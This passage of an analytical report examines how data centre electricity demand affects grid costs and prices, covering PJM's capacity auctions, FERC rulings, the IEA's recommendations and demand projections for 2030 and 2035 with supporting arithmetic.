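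PJM describes FERC's September decision as largely accepting its original plan. But *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* (Howland, 2026) reported that FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about how it divided the costs. The revised version still charges utilities rather than charging data centres directly. *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026) reported that PJM acknowledged when it first filed the plan that the plan's success depended on states protecting ordinary customers from cost shifts.

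FERC's October decision was a greater setback for those who want firm limits. PJM had proposed that large customers without matching new generation accept reduced supply when the grid was short of power. Howland (2026) reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* that FERC said the plan intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory. The ruling makes it harder for PJM to protect existing customers without the states' help.

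### The IEA's recommendations

The IEA proposes three principles for governments and the electricity industry: manage data centre projects and electricity investment together, reward flexibility, and remove barriers to the use of AI in the energy sector.

The IEA recommends reforming connection queues, speeding up permits and improving demand forecasts with more information from technology companies. Spencer and colleagues suggest larger financial commitments from developers, and "use it or lose it" rules that give unused grid capacity to others. They also want more data on how quickly new sites fill up. These measures should help utilities avoid building for demand that never arrives. But larger commitments may favour the richest companies, because a smaller developer could have a sound project but not enough cash to reserve its place.

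Queue reform is probably the easiest of these measures to defend, because only speculators benefit when the same data centre is counted more than once. But it can't remove the cost of serving real projects. For that, the IEA points to tariffs, but it avoids the most disputed question, how to divide the costs, by leaving it to policymakers. This is reasonable for an international agency whose members have very different electricity systems.

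The IEA gives more specific advice on flexibility, favouring faster, non-firm connections for data centres that accept occasional cuts in supply. In the earlier example, 10 TWh of new demand raised the price only because it required $1 billion a year of new equipment. If flexible operation halved that investment, the average price would stay at $100. This works only if grid operators trust data centres to accept the promised cuts, and so build less equipment.

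The third principle is the least related to data centres' effect on prices. AI can help operators predict equipment failures, forecast wind and solar output, and run existing power lines closer to their limits. One system controls more than 1.5 million heating and cooling devices in eight European countries and can cut demand by 2 GW. The IEA estimates that known uses of AI could save 13 exajoules of energy a year by 2035, about 3% of the world's final consumption, if companies overcame the barriers to wider use.

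Those barriers are substantial. Energy companies told the IEA that a lack of digital skills was the largest, and open data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption. Most of the savings would come from using less fuel and electricity in industry, buildings and transport. They may be worth pursuing, but a more efficient factory in Brazil would not lower the bill of a household in Virginia that pays more for electricity because of data centres.

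### The case for full cost recovery

Monitoring Analytics wants PJM to take data centres out of the normal capacity auction. Data centres would first try to contract for their own generation. PJM would then hold a separate auction, with 15-year contracts, for the capacity they still needed, and data centres would pay the resulting price. Other customers would no longer pay for capacity that data centres might never use, or pay higher prices because data centres were competing for the same plants.

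Data centres could easily afford full cost recovery. At the $555 ceiling in PJM's emergency plan, capacity for a 1 GW site would cost about $203 million a year, $84 million more than at the latest auction price. The difference is less than 1% of the $10 billion to $12 billion that Cleanview thinks such a site might earn in annual revenue. It is therefore unlikely to drive away a company that has customers for its computing, though it might deter speculators.

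The main objection to the monitor's proposal is that it could treat customers unfairly. A shortage results from all customers' demand and the closure of old plants, not only from the newest customers. An expanding factory can also raise the auction price, but under the proposal it might still have access to the older, cheaper plants while a data centre next door did not. The monitor's best answer is the scale of data centre growth, which accounted for 97% of the increase in PJM's peak forecast before the December 2025 auction. But FERC's concern about discrimination suggests that such a rule would need a careful legal justification.

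Turbines and grid connections also take time to build, even when money is available. If a separate auction attracted too little new capacity, PJM would have to either make data centres wait or serve them from the plants that supply everyone. Making them wait would mean that a rule about costs also limited growth. Governments have imposed such limits directly where grids were full. Singapore now allocates data centre capacity in rounds after a temporary halt, and Ireland increasingly requires large new customers to locate alongside generation.

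The IEA accepts temporary caps in highly constrained areas but prefers to steer data centres towards places with spare capacity, where they could lower the average price. A nationwide cap would give up those savings. The case for making new data centres bring their own supply or accept interruptions is much stronger in a region like PJM, which is already short of capacity.

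## Projections to 2030 and 2035

Grid operators and utilities use demand forecasts to decide what to build, so forecasting errors cost money. In the best-known projection for data centres, the IEA's Base Case, their electricity use roughly doubles from 485 TWh in 2025 to about 950 TWh in 2030. This scenario depends on assumptions about chip production, investment and shortages.

### The Base Case

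To get from 485 to 950 TWh in five years, consumption has to grow by an average of 14% a year:

(950 ÷ 485)^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 14.4%

The Base Case has a lower average growth rate than the 17% of 2025, but it adds more electricity use each year, an average of 93 TWh compared with 69 TWh in 2025. If growth stayed at 17%, data centres would use about 1,060 TWh in 2030 (485 × 1.17⁵).

Data centres would then use about 3% of the world's electricity. The IEA says they account for slightly less than 10% of the growth in world demand to 2030, which is consistent with its other figures. If world demand grows by 3.6% a year, as the IEA projected in February 2026, it rises by about 5,500 TWh in five years. The 465 TWh increase from data centres is 8% to 9% of that.

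AI-focused data centres would use around 465 TWh in 2030 and all the others about 485 TWh, the same amount as the whole sector used in 2025. Growth would slow much more sharply for the AI-focused group. If these sites used 133 to 155 TWh in 2025, they would need to grow by only 25% to 28% a year to reach 465 TWh, about half their 50% growth in 2025. At 50% a year, they would pass 465 TWh in 2028 or 2029.

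### From accelerator shipments to electricity

The main input is the number of accelerators that manufacturers ship each year. Annual shipments rise 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030 in the Base Case, or 17% a year, in line with projections from the research firm Omdia. By 2030, companies are adding around 20 GW of accelerated servers a year, excluding cooling and conventional servers.

Electricity use depends on how many servers are running, so it keeps rising even if server shipments stop growing, as long as the new servers need more power than those being retired.

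A rough calculation connects server shipments to electricity use. If the power of an average accelerator stays the same, dividing 20 GW by 2.2 gives about 9 GW of accelerated servers in 2025. If shipments then rise evenly to 20 GW, companies install 78 GW from 2026 to 2030. Adding a fifth for cooling and other overhead makes 94 GW, which would use about 395 TWh a year at 48% of capacity, the average for all data centres in 2025. In the Base Case, AI-focused consumption rises by 310 to 330 TWh. The difference could easily come from retirements and from servers delivered during 2030, which run for only part of that year.

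The same method gives a sense of how much the shipment forecast matters:

| Accelerated servers shipped | Total, 2026 to 2030 (GW) | Data centre use in 2030 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Flat at 9 GW a year | 46 | Roughly 800 |
| Even rise to 20 GW a year | 78 | 950 (Base Case) |
| 17 GW in 2026, then 25 GW a year | 117 | Roughly 1,150 |

Only the 950 TWh comes from the IEA. The last row uses the most that memory production could support through 2027, according to the analysts the IEA cites. If accelerator shipments stopped growing and conventional computing grew as the IEA expects, data centres would still use about 65% more electricity in 2030 than in 2025.

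Electricity use also depends on how hard the servers work. The 94 GW in the Base Case calculation would use almost 100 TWh more at 60% of capacity than at 48%. Nobody outside the companies knows this percentage well, so even a forecast with the right chip sales could get the electricity total wrong by a tenth.

### Three alternative cases

The IEA's 2025 study, *Energy and AI*, included three cases besides the Base Case, and the IEA kept all three in 2026. The table gives the 2025 study's values for 2035 and the average growth needed to reach them from 485 TWh in 2025.

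| Case | Main assumptions | Use in 2035 (TWh) | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | Faster adoption of AI; manufacturers expand and waits for grid connections shorten | Over 1,700 | 13% |
| Base | Current trends in AI and investment, held back by shortages | About 1,200 | 9% |
| High Efficiency | Same demand for services as the Base Case, met with less energy | About 970 | 7% |
| Headwinds | Slower adoption, disappointing revenue from AI and local limits on power | About 700 | 4% |

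In the Lift-Off Case, data centres use 45% more electricity in 2035 than in the Base Case and reach about 4.4% of world demand, according to PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030*. Reaching that level would take growth of 13% a year for a decade. That is slower than the sector's growth in both 2024 and 2025, but sustaining it for ten years would be unusual.

The Headwinds Case now requires a slump. If consumption kept growing at 17% a year, it would pass 700 TWh in 2028 and then have to stop growing for seven years to match the case. Possible causes listed by the IEA include higher interest rates, trade restrictions and difficulty making money from AI. Any of these could slow construction, but it would probably take several together to stop growth for that long.

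The High Efficiency Case assumes that developers use smaller and better models and move some computing to phones and laptops, while demand for AI services stays the same as in the Base Case. This rules out any rebound in demand from lower costs, although the IEA itself names the Jevons paradox as a reason why consumption will keep rising. The case's saving of about a fifth is therefore best read as an upper limit for those measures.

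In April 2026 the IEA moved the Lift-Off Case closer to the Base Case for the next few years, because shortages limit how fast the industry can build. It also made the Headwinds and High Efficiency cases diverge from the Base Case somewhat later than before, because investment is already strong and energy-intensive uses such as agents are spreading. All four cases are therefore closer together in the late 2020s than in the 2025 study, and most of the uncertainty lies after 2030.

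### Why record spending hardly moved the projection

The IEA projected in April 2025 that data centres would use 945 TWh of electricity in 2030, and a year later it projected about 950 TWh. In between, the five largest spenders planned a 75% increase in investment for 2026, and the Texas connection queue grew from 130 GW in April 2025 to over 230 GW in January 2026. The IEA left its Base Case almost unchanged because it thinks "real financial and physical frictions" will limit near-term growth, though it acknowledges that booming investment and longer project lists would seem to call for an upward revision.

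This approach is reasonable for connection requests, most of which will come to nothing, but it is harder to defend for spending. Companies that can't get enough memory or turbines may pay more for the same quantity, so part of the extra money buys no extra capacity. If so, the IEA's estimate of the investment needed for the Base Case should have gone up, but it still dates from 2025.

The unchanged total also reflects the IEA's use of shipment projections from IT industry analysts, who already allow for limits on chip production. If those analysts did not raise their 2030 projections by much, the IEA's model would not produce a much higher total, whatever technology companies said about their budgets.

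The IEA sees a greater chance after 2030 that data centres will use more electricity than it projects. Manufacturers will have had time to build factories, grid companies will have finished some of their new lines, and AI's capabilities and the demand for it are growing very quickly. The model is also weakest in this period, because its shipment projections cover only the next five years.

The 2025 study projected that growth would slow to about 5% a year between 2030 and 2035. Growth slows almost automatically if server shipments level off. For example, if 20 GW of new servers ship each year and each server lasts five years, the stock stops growing at 100 GW, because new servers then only replace old ones. Any forecast that shipments will level off in 2030 is a guess, because the industry has more than doubled its output several times in a decade.

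### The July and November reports

The *Electricity Mid-Year Update* of 23 July 2026 covers electricity in general, not just data centres. Xinhua's *L'AIE prévoit une accélération de la demande mondiale d'électricité* (2026) lists data centres among five sources of growth, along with industry, appliances, air conditioning and electric vehicles, but gives no separate figure for them. The update forecasts that world demand will rise by 2,100 TWh between 2025 and 2027. If data centres' electricity use grew at the Base Case's average rate, it would rise by about 150 TWh, or 7% of the world increase. If it grew by 26% in 2026, as in the June forecast covered by IANS, and by 14% in 2027, data centres would account for about 10% of the increase.

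Euronews' *Data centre energy consumption could double by 2030 straining grids, IEA warns* (2026) reports that data centres will use roughly 1,000 TWh a year by 2030 in the Stated Policies Scenario. News coverage has sometimes left unclear which IEA report it was describing, but this figure comes from the *World Energy Outlook 2026*, not the April study, which gives 950 TWh. The article appeared on 19 November, the day the *Outlook* came out, and Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, attributes the same number to the *Outlook* by name.

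The Stated Policies Scenario includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force. The Current Policies Scenario counts only those already in law or in effect (Evans, 2026, *IEA*). The distinction probably matters more for how power plants generate electricity than for how much data centres use, since few governments have policies that directly limit computing.

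The 1,000 TWh figure may not be an upward revision. Press reports give it as a round number, and Kitson describes it as double the current level, which would be 970 TWh. The April study also gave a figure of just over 1,000 TWh for 2030, but that was the electricity that power plants would generate for data centres, including losses on the way. Taken at face value, the new figure is 5% higher than the Base Case and implies growth of 16% a year from 2025, slightly below the growth rate in 2025. Evans reports that the *Outlook*'s main scenarios changed little from the previous year, despite the disruption to oil and gas supplies through the Strait of Hormuz.

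Kitson also reports that data centres' carbon dioxide emissions rise by 70% by 2030. If consumption doubles by then, emissions per unit of electricity fall by about 15%. That average covers regions with very different power sources. In 2030, gas supplies around 60% of data centres' electricity in the United States, coal supplies nearly half in China, and renewables supply about 70% in the European Union.

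*AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports $4 trillion of investment, little changed from $3.9 trillion in the Base Case. It also mentions 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 GW. These would require $2 trillion to $2.5 trillion at the IEA's cost per kilowatt, more than half of the total. If all of them opened by 2030 and ran at 48% to 75% of capacity, they would use 210 to 330 TWh a year, or 40% to 64% of the increase the IEA projects. Delays at a dozen of these sites could therefore noticeably change the world total.

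The *Outlook* treats grids as a bigger obstacle than chips. In Texas, Virginia, Finland and the United Kingdom, the data centres waiting for a grid connection have a combined capacity greater than current peak electricity demand, according to Stenlund (2026), in *Ny prognos*. The IEA expects the world's peak demand to rise by 40% to 50% by 2035, which would require building about 26 million kilometres of power lines and replacing or upgrading another 16 million. Most of those lines would serve other customers, but they need the same transformers, cables and skilled workers as the lines to data centres.

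### Other forecasts

Forecasts for 2030 are similar even when they start from different estimates for 2025. In November 2025, the research firm Gartner projected that data centres' electricity use would rise from 448 TWh in 2025 to 980 TWh in 2030.

| Forecast | Starting point (TWh) | 2030 (TWh) | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, April 2025 | 415 in 2024 | 945 | 15% |
| Gartner, November 2025 | 448 in 2025 | 980 | 17% |
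| IEA, April 2026 | 485 in 2025 | 950 | 14% |
| IEA, November 2026 | 485 in 2025 | About 1,000 | 16% |

Gartner expects AI-optimised servers to use 432 TWh in 2030, or 44% of the total, which is also similar to the 49% the IEA expects AI-focused data centres to use. The agreement among the forecasts is less reassuring than it looks, because all the forecasters rely on the same few companies' plans and on a small group of firms that track server sales, so they could easily be wrong together.

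Forecasts for the United States vary much more. In late 2024 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, whose method the IEA adopted, projected that US data centres would use between 325 and 580 TWh in 2028. PV Tech reports that the IEA's 2025 study projected 130% growth in US consumption by 2030, which would take it from 183 TWh in 2024 to about 420 TWh. If consumption grew at a constant rate from 224 TWh in 2025 to that level, it would reach roughly 327 TWh in 2028, just above the bottom of the laboratory's range.

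Growth in 2026 may already be ahead of the IEA's path. If the 26% growth that IANS reported applied to the IEA's own total, data centres would use about 611 TWh in 2026, and growth would then have to drop below 12% a year for the Base Case to be right. The insurance broker Howden puts the current growth of data centre demand at 19% a year, according to *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026). If that rate lasted until 2030, consumption would reach about 1,160 TWh, though Howden's figure is not a forecast.

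### The IEA's record

The IEA has overestimated growth in data centre electricity use before. In January 2024, its report *Electricity 2024* projected that data centres, AI and cryptocurrencies would together use 620 to 1,050 TWh in 2026, with a central figure of just over 800 TWh. News stories mostly repeated the top of the range, as "more than 1,000 TWh", and often did not mention cryptocurrencies.

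The IEA's later studies of data centres exclude cryptocurrency mining, which the 2024 report projected would use about 160 TWh in 2026. Subtracting that leaves around 640 TWh for data centres in the central projection. If consumption grows by 14% to 26% in 2026, it will reach about 555 to 610 TWh. The central projection would then be 5% to 15% too high, which is respectable for a forecast made at the start of a boom. The top of the range, after the same subtraction, would be roughly 50% too high.

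It is too early to judge the shipment-based projections that followed in 2025. Growth in 2025 was slightly above the 15% average implied by the first of them, but both the projection and the estimate of actual growth come from the IEA's model. The published figure for 2030 has so far risen slightly, from 945 to 950 and then to about 1,000 TWh.

Growth has already shifted towards the United States relative to the IEA's projections. In its 2025 study, the IEA projected that the United States and China would provide almost 80% of growth to 2030, with consumption rising by 130% in the United States and 170% in China. This implies average growth of 15% a year in the United States and 18% in China. In 2025, consumption grew by 22% in the United States and 15% in China. One year is limited evidence, and the IEA did not say growth would be steady, but China would now have to grow by almost 19% a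 year to reach its 2030 figure, while the United States could slow to 13%. Even if the global projection proves accurate, the US projection could mislead utilities there.

### Why the Base Case could be too low

Chip supply is the most direct reason to think the Base Case may be too low. Memory production could already support up to 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027, while the Base Case has companies adding around 20 GW a year by 2030. For the Base Case to be right, manufacturers would have to stay below their present limit, or demand would have to weaken after they had built new factories. If companies installed 25 GW a year from 2027, data centres would use roughly 1,150 TWh in 2030, about a fifth more than in the Base Case.

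Spending leads to a similar conclusion. If the five largest companies kept investing $715 billion a year until 2030, they could pay for 70 to 90 GW of AI data centres, compared with the 94 GW in the calculation above. Chinese companies, smaller cloud providers and governments would add to that. Some of the money goes on warehouses and replacement servers, and prices may keep rising. Even so, the world total would fall to the Base Case only if the five companies cut their budgets or got much less for their money.

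Agents could raise electricity consumption by giving companies a reason to buy more chips and by keeping existing chips busy at night, when fewer people are typing questions. At the IEA's rough estimate of 50 Wh per task, 10 billion agentic tasks a day would use about 180 TWh a year, more than half of the growth in AI-focused data centres' consumption in the Base Case. The energy per task will probably fall well before companies run that many. But as long as chips are scarce, using less energy per task will mainly let companies run more tasks.

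### Why it could be too high

The opposing case is mostly financial. The technology companies have started to borrow heavily, and by October 2026 two of them were spending more than their businesses brought in. If AI revenue disappoints, lenders could become more cautious just as the bills for the largest sites come due. Server orders can fall quickly, because a company can cancel next year's chips far more easily than a half-finished building.

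Electricity use would respond slowly to a fall in orders. Even if shipments stayed at their 2025 level, consumption would reach about 800 TWh in 2030. To keep it near 700 TWh, companies would have to buy fewer accelerators each year than in 2025, or switch off machines they already own. Such a crash is possible, since both happened with telecommunications equipment after the boom of the late 1990s.

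Construction delays are more likely than a crash. If 10 GW of servers were waiting for power in 2030, data centre electricity use would be about 50 TWh lower. Most projects in the Texas queue will never open, but the IEA did not count them in its Base Case, so their cancellation is no reason to lower it. Cancellations matter only if they include sites meant for servers that companies have already ordered.

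Efficiency is the hardest factor to judge. Past forecasts of runaway computing demand were wrong because of efficiency gains. Such gains would reduce consumption now only if companies had more computing power than they could use, and there was no sign of that by late 2026.

The two sets of arguments apply to different years. Until about 2028, the evidence favours higher growth than in the Base Case, because companies have already ordered the servers and started construction. The financial risks increase towards the end of the decade, when growth depends on orders that companies have not yet placed. A planner who needs a single number for 2030 could reasonably use 1,000 TWh, and perhaps also test 800 TWh in case the chip market stalls and 1,150 TWh in case it runs at its limit.

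### AI's effects on other energy use

AI also affects energy use outside data centres. If it makes economies grow faster, factories, offices and households will use more energy. The IEA's modelling suggests that growth driven by AI could add 1% to 4% to energy demand in 2035. The effect depends on how widely businesses adopt AI, how much more they then produce, and whether the extra output takes a lot of energy to make, like steel, or little, like software.

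The IEA estimates that known applications of AI could save up to 13 exajoules a year by 2035 if companies overcame the barriers to using them. One exajoule is about 278 TWh, so the 1,200 TWh that data centres use in 2035 in the 2025 study's Base Case equals 4.3 exajoules, about a third of the possible saving. This comparison somewhat understates data centres' energy use, because a coal or gas power plant burns two or more units of fuel to produce one unit of electricity. The saving is also only a potential one, whereas data centres are already consuming electricity.

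The extra economic growth could cancel the saving. The saving of 13 exajoules is about 3% of the world's current final energy consumption, which is within the 1% to 4% range for the additional demand. The two effects also tend to occur together, since companies that use AI to cut their energy bills will often also use it to expand.
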